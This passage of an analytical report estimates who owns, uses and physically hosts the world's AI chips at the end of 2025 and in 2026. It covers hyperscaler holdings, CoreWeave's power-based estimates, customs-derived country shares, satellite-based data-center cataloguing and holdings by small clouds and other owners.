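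The revision cut the January estimate of Amazon's own chips by about 0.7 million H100e, to about 1.2 million. Epoch AI assigns Amazon and Google equal shares of Nvidia's recent sales, so Amazon probably also had about 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips, for a total of about 2.4 million.

Epoch AI originally wrote that the five companies controlled about two thirds of the world's computing power, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips, about 1 million H100e, twice, once as Oracle's and again in the "Other" category, which covers smaller owners. This inflated the world total by about 5% until Epoch AI corrected it on 15 April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data. With the true total of 20 million H100e, the five companies' 71% share is 14.2 million, which is 68% of the inflated total of 21 million. The double counting therefore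 accounts for most of the difference between the original and corrected shares, and rounding and other revisions may account for the rest.

Subtracting the other four companies' holdings from 14.2 million H100e leaves 3.5 million for Microsoft. A separate calculation gives about 3.2 million. Microsoft's share of Nvidia's revenue is a little over twice Google's, which implies about 2.9 million H100e of Nvidia chips, and AMD chips add roughly 0.3 million.

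### CoreWeave's chips, estimated from electricity

CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, and it publishes enough about its power supply for outsiders to estimate its chips without using Nvidia's accounts. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. In 2024 it therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts:

290,000,000 watts ÷ 197,000 chips = 1,472 watts per chip

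Nearly all of these chips were H100s and H200s, which draw up to 700 watts each. The rest of the 1,472 watts per GPU went to processors, memory, fans, switches and other equipment. Epoch AI checked the figure by taking the rated power of an H100 server, 1,275 watts per GPU, and adding 14% for equipment outside the server, which gives about 1,454 watts, or 1% less. Both calculations assume that CoreWeave reports IT power, as companies of its kind usually do.

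For 2025, CoreWeave reported its power capacity each quarter but not its number of GPUs. Capacity rose from 360 to 850 megawatts, mostly in the second half of the year. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and installed them after a delay that shrank from about three months to five weeks. It estimated that a B200 needs 2,080 watts and a B300 needs 2,258, including each chip's share of the power for other equipment. Dividing the new capacity by these figures gives about 247,000 more GPUs, for a total of 497,000, or 781,000 H100e.

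Assuming that all the chips were H100s, at 1,472 watts each, would have given an estimate of 577,000 chips for 850 megawatts. That would have overstated the number of chips by 16% and understated their computing power by 26%, because the newer Blackwell chips do more computation per watt. A power figure is therefore of limited use without some idea of how old the hardware is.

Epoch AI also estimated how many chips CoreWeave had bought but not yet switched on. Including them brings CoreWeave's holding to about 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI puts these unused chips at 79,000 GPUs, but its total of 520,000 GPUs implies only about 23,000. The 79,000 figure is close to what CoreWeave would have needed for the whole first quarter of 2026, but the method was meant to include only the chips for the first five weeks.

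Two checks support the estimated total for CoreWeave's installed chips. At typical rental prices, those chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion in revenue that CoreWeave reported. The Abilene data center has about 864 H100e per megawatt. At the same ratio, CoreWeave would have 734,000 H100e, 6% below the estimate.

CoreWeave expects to have about 1.7 gigawatts of power capacity by the end of 2026. If it fills the added capacity with Blackwells, it will gain about 1 million H100e and more than double its computing power in a year.

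### SpaceX and Chinese companies

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI developer xAI, which became part of SpaceX in 2026, owns most of the chips it uses. Nearly all of them are in two data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and the company has described the hardware in unusual detail. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and Colossus 2 had 110,000 Blackwells. Together these chips come to about 550,000 H100e. The count mostly covers working chips, so xAI may have owned others it had not yet installed. By mid-2026, the two sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100e, according to Epoch AI.

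Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, less than any of the four largest hyperscalers. It puts their Nvidia chips at about 400,000 H100e, counting the models Nvidia made for China and 10 to 20% of the A100s Nvidia sold before American export controls began in 2022. Huawei's chips add more than 700,000 if the company sold everything it made, so Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main official source of AI computing power.

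The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also does not show how the Chinese total is divided among companies or how much the state owns. The "China" category covers all buyers based in mainland China and does not mean that the Chinese government owns the chips, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out.

### How many owners hold most of the stock

Adding up the largest holdings shows how concentrated ownership was at the end of 2025. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are the approximate ones derived above, and the percentages assume a world total of 20 million H100e.

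| Owner | H100e (millions) | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 18% | 43% |
| Amazon | 2.4 | 12% | 55% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12% | 66% |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% | 75% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% | 78% |

Three companies were probably enough to reach 50%. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together had 53%, even using the lower estimate of 3.2 million for Microsoft. All five hyperscalers together barely reached 70%, so a small error in the data could raise the number of companies needed to six.

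Reaching 80% took considerably more owners. With xAI included, the total was still about 400,000 H100e short. Tesla reported having 120,000 in September 2025, which would leave 280,000. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 averaged fewer than 57,000 H100e each, and closing the gap would have taken at least five of average size, for a total of about 13 owners. The total could be closer to ten if a few Chinese companies have large holdings.

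All seven companies in the table are American, so the US government has legal power over the owners of about 78% of the world's AI computing power. But other parties may also have a claim to the chips. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, and outside investors own part of Colossus 2. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips at Abilene, while other companies own the site. Epoch AI also reports that some owners have pledged their data centers as security for loans. A government that wanted to buy or confiscate the chips might therefore have to deal with lenders and investors as well.

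The shares are also getting old, because Epoch AI's published ownership series ends in the fourth quarter of 2025. The world's stock has probably more than doubled since then, so most of the computing power that existed in December 2026 falls outside these estimates. The hyperscalers' share could have risen or fallen. They were buying a smaller part of Nvidia's output at the start of 2026, but Google's TPU shipments grew quickly later in the year.

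### Who uses the chips

The developers of the most advanced AI models use much less computing power than the hyperscalers own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated the computing power of the five developers that probably had the most. The estimates cover research, training and running models for customers.

| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
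|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or about 38% of the 16 million in operation, assuming chips take one quarter to install. OpenAI and Anthropic, which owned almost none of their hardware, used about 18%.

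Among companies that rent their chips, OpenAI has the best-supported estimate because it has disclosed its power capacity. Anthropic's estimate depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI has reasons to distort a rival's number, so Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo put its power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's. To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have expanded late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which were Trainiums and TPUs.

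Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69% were running, which gives 3.4 million. Google has said that about half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half, mainly to serve business customers, and 57% of the other half:

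0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

DeepMind therefore had about 46% of 3.4 million H100e, or 1.6 million. The two percentages for DeepMind are largely guesswork, so the top of its interval is two and a half times the bottom. The calculation also implies that 1.5 million of Google's H100e were not yet running, which is more than Anthropic used in total.

Meta divides its chips in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab used about half of the company's working chips, and that the rest mostly ran systems that select which posts and advertisements to show people. Across the industry, chips the five developers did not use also ran openly available models, smaller companies' products, and systems for video, biology and robotics. Some ran OpenAI's models on Microsoft's own cloud service, which Epoch AI does not count as OpenAI's use.

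This arrangement makes it easier to stop the leading developers, because a handful of cloud companies could cut off OpenAI and Anthropic without anyone moving a chip. But the hardware's owners could still use it themselves or rent it to someone else. Removing the hardware would also disrupt services unrelated to advanced AI.

In 2026, it became harder to tell who uses chips from who owns them. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Google, the world's largest owner, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October. SpaceX still owns these chips, but a count of its holdings no longer shows how much computing power its own AI lab can use.

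OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of the world's AI computing power is probably rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than it paid for cloud computing in all of 2025, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies' computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, their combined share will double in about two and a half years. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects them to control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028. He reasons that they will get half of all new capacity by the end of 2027 and that new chips will do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

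### Sales of TPUs to other companies

Anthropic has also begun to buy its own chips. It ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7s from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. In March 2026, Broadcom's Hock Tan spoke of 1 gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic that year. Epoch AI estimates that this is roughly 600,000 chips, at about 1,700 watts per chip including other computing equipment. That would be 10 to 20% of the TPUs that analysts expected Broadcom to make in 2026.

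Those chips would total nearly 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic was using from all sources at the end of 2025. If the deliveries go as planned and Anthropic is the legal owner, it will go from owning almost nothing to owning about as much as SpaceX had in mid-2026. Ownership may not be that simple, because the chips appear to be going to a data center that the cloud company Fluidstack is developing with Anthropic, and Epoch AI calls that project's structure complicated.

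The sales also undermine the method for counting Google's chips, which treated all of Broadcom's TPU revenue as Google's purchases. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the quarter to early August 2026, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic's 600,000 chips arrive evenly over the year, about 150,000 of those were for Anthropic. Counting those 150,000 as Google's would overstate its holding by about 350,000 H100e in one quarter.

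## Working out which countries and sites hold the chips

A government can send inspectors or police only to buildings on its own territory, so it matters where the chips are, and ownership figures do not show this. Outsiders can use trade statistics to trace most of the stock, but only to the country it went to. They can also find the exact locations of individual sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, but this research probably covers less than half of the world's working computing power.

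### Country shares from customs records

TSMC fabricates most advanced accelerators in Taiwan, so nearly all of them cross a border on the way to a data center. Many cross more than one because other firms build them into servers along the way. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, launched in October 2026, combines customs records from around the world with domestic production figures. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

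The accounting behind this kind of estimate is simple in principle:

chips in a country = imports − exports + domestic production

Domestic production matters most for China, because a Huawei chip made and installed there never passes through customs. Exports matter most for trading hubs, which re-export many of the servers they import. If a re-export goes unrecorded, the hub appears to hold chips that are somewhere else. Two countries' records of the same shipment also sometimes disagree. Customs offices record goods by value, so an analyst has to convert dollars into computing power, which raises the same problems with prices as in the sales estimates.

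These shares imply that, of the mid-2026 stock of about 33 million H100e, roughly 24 million are in the United States, 3 million in China and 6 million elsewhere. Those 6 million are about as much as the five leading AI developers were using at the end of 2025, and a US-China agreement covering every chip in both countries would not include them.

Malaysia is probably among the largest of the other hosts. Epoch AI estimates that the DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor Bahru has about 473 megawatts (MW) of IT power, which makes it one of the largest AI data centers in the world. Epoch AI projected that the campus would have about 490,000 H100e by October 2026, and DayOne has another site nearby at Kempas. The United Arab Emirates could overtake Malaysia. In June, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's Stargate campus there to open in December 2026 with 250,000 H100e and to reach 2 million by 2028. Epoch AI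 also lists smaller sites in Indonesia and Portugal. Oracle had about 84,000 H100e at Batam in Indonesia, and the British cloud company Nscale had about 32,000 at Sines in Portugal and planned to have 470,000 by late 2027.

American companies own a larger share of the world's computing power than is located in the United States. The seven largest owners, all American, held about 78% at the end of 2025. If only 72% was in the United States, then at least 6%, or 1.2 million H100e, was in American-owned chips in other countries. The true amount is probably higher, because smaller American companies also own chips and some foreign companies keep theirs in the United States. The comparison is rough because the 72% also covers chips delivered in 2026.

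### Why China's share is 5% by one count and 10% by another

The share of just over 5% that Epoch AI found by counting owners consists of about 400,000 H100e of legally bought Nvidia chips and 700,000 of Huawei's. It leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at 660,000 H100e through 2025. Adding them gives:

400,000 + 700,000 + 660,000 = 1.76 million H100e

This is 8.8% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by then, a total that already includes smuggled chips. Smuggling therefore explains most of the difference between the two shares and could explain all of it. China's share is 7% at the low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval (290,000) and 13.5% at the high end (1.6 million).

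Customs data can capture some of this trade even when the sellers conceal it, because Chinese customs may record the arrival of servers that the exporting country never recorded as leaving for China. Counts by location and by ownership also differ on other chips. A foreign company's accelerators in Shanghai count as Chinese only by location, and a Chinese company's accelerators in Malaysia count as Chinese only by ownership.

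The periods differ too, but Huawei's output in 2026 cannot have raised China's share. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Nvidia accounts for a little under two thirds of the world's supply, so Huawei would produce at most about 2.5% of the new total. If China's share rose in 2026, the extra chips came from abroad.

### An early catalogue of clusters

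Before Epoch AI had customs estimates, the best evidence on location came from lists of individual machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers about 500 systems. The United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset, and China 15%. Companies' share grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while governments and universities fell behind.

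The dataset covered an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power, so its country shares are weak evidence about the whole. If it covered 15%, the American systems that made up 75% of the dataset were 11% of the world's total. The location of the 85% outside the dataset was unknown, so the data alone would have been consistent with any American share from 11% to 96%. The customs figure of 72% is valuable because it comes from a different method and is close to 75%.

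The customs figure for China is about 10%, lower than the dataset's 15%. That is surprising, because a list based on public information should miss more in China than elsewhere. In an analysis of AI investment, the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned clusters. The most likely explanation is that the dataset missed even more of the American hardware. Most of the stock belongs to hyperscalers, whose ordinary data centers do not appear in the news as named supercomputers. The American stock has also grown quickly since early 2025.

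Companies' share has continued to rise. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put the share held by all companies at 80%, and by the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI alone held almost that much. Companies also own the five largest sites today.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centers

Epoch AI's current catalogue covers data centers rather than single machines. It defines a site as one or more buildings near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, that have the same hardware owner or operator and run AI chips. The buildings don't have to form one cluster.

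Researchers first hear of a site from a company announcement, a news report, a commercial database or a post on social media. They then look for it in satellite images. They can tell a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of rows of cooling units with large fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings there that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Searching for one site sometimes reveals others, as when researchers looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio found new buildings belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

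Permits add details that images lack. Backup generators burn diesel, so American data centers normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. The generators' total power often indicates a site's peak demand, though some of the largest sites now have much less backup power than they use. Permit applications for gas turbines may also include building plans, an address and the owner's name. Rules on publishing these documents vary a lot within the United States and even more between countries.

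To turn an image into a power estimate, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and calculates how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so this is a good guide to IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

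When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, so its formula for estimating power from cooling equipment gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI now expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The cooling method does not work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

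The researchers then divide to convert power into chips, as in the CoreWeave estimate. For most sites, they infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about one quarter before the building opened. A few owners disclose the type. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing described the first part of Colossus 2 as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of power. At 2.53 H100e each, that is 278,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that satellite imagery showed 121 chillers at the site at the time, enough for about 200 MW, which is close to the company's figure.

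### How much of the stock the catalogue covers

| Date | Sites | Share of the world's working AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 13 | About 15% |
| March 2026 | – | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*, which covered only large American sites. The September figure is from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Coverage grew mainly because Epoch AI studied more sites, but the 13 sites added since September raised it by only two percentage points. Added sites raise the share only if they more than offset growth in the rest of the world's stock.

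The latest figure has a wide 90% interval, from 30 to 79%, but its central estimate can be checked. If chips take one quarter to install, those working in early December are the ones sold by early September, or about 38 million H100e at the growth rates of recent quarters. The latest figure would then put about 17.5 million of them in the catalogue. The catalogue's 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power, according to Epoch AI, and the five largest average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. Applying that average to all 99 sites gives 17.2 million. The close match shows that Epoch AI's numbers are consistent with each other, but it is not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI calculates most sites' computing power from their electricity.

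The catalogue deliberately leaves out most older and smaller data centers. With a few exceptions, it includes only sites that opened in 2024 or later, and the usual minimum is about 100 MW of IT power at full build-out, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The minimum is lower outside the United States, to give other countries better coverage. Even so, China had only three of the 86 sites in September, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, and this count reflects what researchers can verify from public sources more than where companies are building.

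Sites missing from Epoch AI's list are not necessarily secret. Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips and know which buildings hold them. A government that could compel those companies to hand over their records would start with a much longer list.

### Converting megawatts into H100e

Many sources give a data center's electricity but not its chips. Stargate Abilene, the Texas data center that Oracle equips for OpenAI, is a convenient standard for converting one to the other, because its developer, Crusoe, has said that each building holds 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports. The site's total of 1,019,000 H100e comes to about 127,000 for each of eight buildings. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power each building needs, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147:

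127,000 H100e ÷ 147 MW = 864 H100e per MW

This ratio is for total facility power, including cooling. The computing equipment alone has 824 MW across the site, which gives a higher ratio:

1,019,000 H100e ÷ 824 MW = 1,237 H100e per MW of IT power

Confusing the two causes an error of 30 to 43%. For instance, multiplying CoreWeave's capacity by Abilene's 864 H100e per megawatt gives a figure close to Epoch AI's estimate of the company's chips, but the match is a coincidence because CoreWeave's capacity is probably IT power. Abilene's ratio for IT power gives 1.05 million H100e, which is too high because half of CoreWeave's GPUs are older Hoppers, which provide only about 680 H100e per megawatt of IT power. The Abilene figures therefore don't support the CoreWeave estimate.

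The facility ratio works reasonably well for the catalogue as a whole. The 99 sites need 20.4 GW, which at 864 H100e per megawatt gives 17.6 million H100e, about the same as the two estimates above. Abilene has only Blackwells, so this estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

### The largest sites

| Site | Chip owner | H100e | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,184 |
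| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,237 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 | 789 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 1,209 |

These are Epoch AI's estimates for early December 2026. New Carlisle is second by electricity but third by computing power, because it runs Amazon's Trainium chips, which do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Blackwells. All five sites are in the United States, as are most of the others in the catalogue, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia.

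The figures change quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. That month it raised its figure for Abilene from 764,000 to 1,019,000 H100e, according to its *AI data centers updates*. A six-month-old list of sites may have the right addresses but miss half the chips at some of them.

In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100 equivalents. Amazon's New Carlisle site reached 300,000 in June 2025 and 690,000 in March 2026, and Colossus 2 passed 1 million in mid-2026. The trend is based on only ten records, and when Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Later growth fits the trend well, though. The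 record rose almost fifteenfold in the 27 months from Colossus 1 in September 2024 to Colossus 2 today, which is also a doubling every seven months.

The record for electricity use at a single site has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing power, because better chips raised the computing power per megawatt at the largest sites by about 40% a year.

The largest site has grown faster than the world's stock, which grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Colossus 1 had about 3% of the world's working computing power in September 2024, and Colossus 2 has about 4% now. Colossus 2 has a smaller share of the chips, at 2%, since its 1,475,000 H100 equivalents correspond to roughly 580,000 Blackwells out of more than 30 million accelerators worldwide.

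In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects that the largest sites will then grow in several jumps, reaching 3.5 million H100e at QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana around the beginning of 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin is the largest planned site by power, at about 2,260 MW in the second quarter of 2028. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* forecast that the leading system in 2030 would have 2 million chips and need 9 GW, about four times as much power as Fairwater Wisconsin.

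### Huawei's site at Horinger

The best-documented large site with Chinese chips is Huawei's data center at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. It has an estimated 81,000 H100e of computing power and 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The computing power comes from about 112,000 Ascend chips, nearly all of them 910Cs.

Epoch AI had no American-style permits to consult, so it had to rely more on satellite images. It judged that a building was working when the fans on its cooling towers left colored streaks in the image, a sign that they were turning. In March 2026, the researchers saw water vapor above one building but none above its neighbor, which still had a crane over it, so they counted only the first. By May, the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. The researchers also considered a report that about 76% of the racks in the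 area's data centers were in use.

Ben Cottier of Epoch AI reported in early November that Horinger had 7% as much computing power as Colossus 2. That was correct when Colossus 2 had 1,112,000 H100e, but Colossus 2 has since expanded, and the figure is now 5.5%. Horinger should reach 104,000 H100e when its next building opens, which Epoch AI expects in late December, and 141,000 in early 2028.

Horinger has 476 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with 1,184 at Colossus 2. Matching Colossus 2's computing power with Horinger's chips would take about 3.1 GW, more than any data center Epoch AI expects by 2028.

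Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei is larger than Horinger, with about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. Epoch AI also lists a Huawei campus at Wuhu and a site at Ulanqab. If those two were each as large as Zhangbei, the four sites, including Horinger, would together have about 470,000 H100e. That is a seventh of the 3.3 million China would have if it held 10% of the mid-2026 stock. The customs data indicate that the rest of China's chips exist, but the public catalogue does not show where they are.

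### How many sites hold a quarter or half of the stock

A quarter of the 38 million H100e now working would be 9.5 million. The five largest sites have half of that. The next in size is probably Google's campus at Pryor, Oklahoma, with 637,000 H100e. For the rest, the fullest public list is Epoch AI's June dataset, which gives each site's computing power by date and includes projections for the following months. Adding up the sites from the largest down, with projections only to the end of October, gives these totals:

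| Number of sites | Combined H100e | Share of working computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 million | 13% |
| 10 | 7.2 million | 19% |
| 21 | 9.6 million | 25% |
| 99 (whole catalogue) | About 17.5 million | 46% |

About 20 sites therefore hold a quarter of the world's working AI computing power. The number of sites could be lower, because Epoch AI has added many since June and some may be larger than those at the bottom of this list. Delays would raise the number. Epoch AI had expected Prometheus to reach 1 million H100e in October, but the site had only 770,000 in early December. Epoch AI had also expected QTS Cedar Rapids to open in mid-November with 990,000, which would have made it the third largest, but it is not in the top five and the sum above excludes it.

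Chips in warehouses or waiting for installation also have to be located. Including them, the whole stock is probably 45 to 50 million H100e, and it would take more than 30 of the sites in the June data to hold a quarter of that.

No public list of sites can be relied on to cover half of the world's AI chips. The catalogue covers an estimated 46% of the working total, which leaves it about 1.5 million H100e short of half. Its 78 sites outside the top 21 average about 100,000 H100e each. If the largest missing sites have 50,000 to 100,000 each, adding 15 to 30 of them would reach half, for a total of about 115 to 130 sites. This number depends heavily on the catalogue's true coverage. If coverage is 79%, the top of Epoch AI's interval, the sites already listed hold more than half of the chips. If it is 30%, reaching half would take several hundred sites.

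The computing power outside the catalogue is about 20 million H100e, as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. It would fill about 400 data centers at 50,000 H100e each, or 2,000 at 10,000 each. A site of the smaller size needs only 8 to 15 MW with most current chips. Public sources do not show which number of sites is closer to the truth.

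## Counting the chips held by universities, small clouds and private owners

Epoch AI's ownership estimates cover the largest holders and leave everyone else in a category called "Other". It contains about a quarter of Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. Subtracting the other estimates from the world total gives its size at the end of 2025, in millions of H100e:

20 (world) − 14.2 (hyperscalers) − 0.85 (CoreWeave) − 0.55 (xAI) − 1.1 (legal Chinese holdings) = 3.3

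This remainder was about a sixth of the world's computing power. Epoch AI thinks smugglers mostly bought from server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, so roughly 660,000 H100e of the remainder had probably gone to China illegally. The other 2.6 million H100e belonged to small clouds, governments, universities and ordinary companies.

### How fast the remainder is growing

Nvidia has published a related figure since May 2026, when its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) introduced a new split of data-center revenue. One category, "Hyperscale", covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and the other covers AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. The second is broader than Epoch AI's "Other" because it includes CoreWeave and probably SpaceX.

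Customers outside Hyperscale accounted for $88 billion, or 45%, of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the year to January 2026, according to Nvidia. In the quarter to October 2026, they accounted for $47.5 billion, or 44%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing.

Nvidia seems to have moved some customers into Hyperscale during the year, which would explain why the share of data-center revenue from its other customers looks flat. In May, it put Hyperscale revenue for the quarter to April at $37.9 billion. According to Estrada (2026) in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from…*, it reported $49 billion for the next quarter in August and called this a 13% rise, which implies $43.4 billion for the earlier quarter. Similarly, the November figures show 195% growth for customers outside Hyperscale,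 which implies revenue of $16.1 billion a year earlier, but Nvidia's May table gives $20.9 billion. On the newer definition, these customers' share of data-center revenue rose from about 31% to 44% in a year.

The remainder has therefore probably kept pace with the world's stock, although CoreWeave and SpaceX account for some of the growth. If it was still a sixth of the total in December 2026, it came to 7.5 to 8 million H100e, including smuggled chips.

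### Small clouds and national projects

Epoch AI thinks that neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, including Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and Crusoe, may own most of the remaining Nvidia chips. One estimate is that CoreWeave is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 owned at most about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or a third of the remaining 2.6 million. For neoclouds to have owned a majority, companies in Asia and the Middle East or very small ones must have owned a good part of it. However, CoreWeave has an interest in citing a flattering estimate, and the estimate may compare revenue or electricity rather than chips.

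Neocloud revenue gives another rough estimate. Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, a newsletter article, puts the total at about $12 billion a quarter in mid-2026, most of it earned by six companies. When Epoch AI checked its estimate for CoreWeave, it assumed that a Hopper rents for $2 an hour and a Blackwell for $3, and that customers rent each chip 80% of the time. Under those assumptions, earning $12 billion a quarter would take 3.4 million H100e if all the chips were Hoppers and 5.8 million if all were Blackwells. Nvidia said in May that H100 rental prices had risen 20% since January, and applying that increase to all chips lowers the range to 2.9 to 4.8 million.

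CoreWeave probably had about 1.3 million H100e by then, halfway between its 2025 holding and its target for the end of 2026. That leaves 1.6 to 3.5 million for the other neoclouds, or roughly 30 to 65% of a remainder of 5.5 million. The range is consistent with Epoch AI's view but too wide to confirm it.

Many neocloud chips are in fairly large buildings. Nvidia said in May that its partners had more than 80 data centers above 10 megawatts, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. A 10-megawatt site would have about 7,000 H100e with Hoppers or 12,000 with Blackwells.

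Nvidia also reports sales for "sovereign AI", its marketing term for projects that governments outside the United States promote to build up their national capabilities. These sales made up 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025. Nvidia shipped about 8 million H100e that year, so the sovereign share would be about 1.2 million. Adding this to the neocloud figures would count some chips twice, because companies own most of these projects and many of those companies are neoclouds. Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main customers' home countries. Two neoclouds, Nebius and Nscale, have their headquarters in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, respectively.

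Nvidia's sovereign revenue grew by more than 80% in the year to April 2026, slightly less than the 92% growth of its data-center business as a whole. Nvidia says its AI hardware is now in nearly 40 countries. Some planned projects are far larger than anything these countries have today. Humain, a Saudi company, has announced up to 600,000 GB300s, or 1.5 million H100e, and South Korea's national program has announced 260,000 Blackwells, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). But only 5% of the roughly 2 million GB200s and GB300s in the index were in operation on 1 July 2026, and about 80% had only been announced.

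### Companies that run their own chips

The 120,000 H100e that Tesla reported are for training only, so they leave out the computers in its cars, which use Tesla's own chips. Tesla did not explain how it converted its chips to H100e. Air Street Press lists one Tesla cluster, Cortex, with about 66,000 H100e, so a large part of Tesla's capacity may be elsewhere.

The index also gives chip counts for smaller holders. The table converts them at 1 H100e per Hopper and 2.53 per Blackwell.

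| Owner or system | Chips in operation, July 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Cortex | – | 66,000 |
| Mistral, an AI developer in France | 13,800 Blackwells | 35,000 |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | 10,000 Blackwells | 25,000 |
| Voltage Park, a US neocloud | 24,000 Hoppers | 24,000 |
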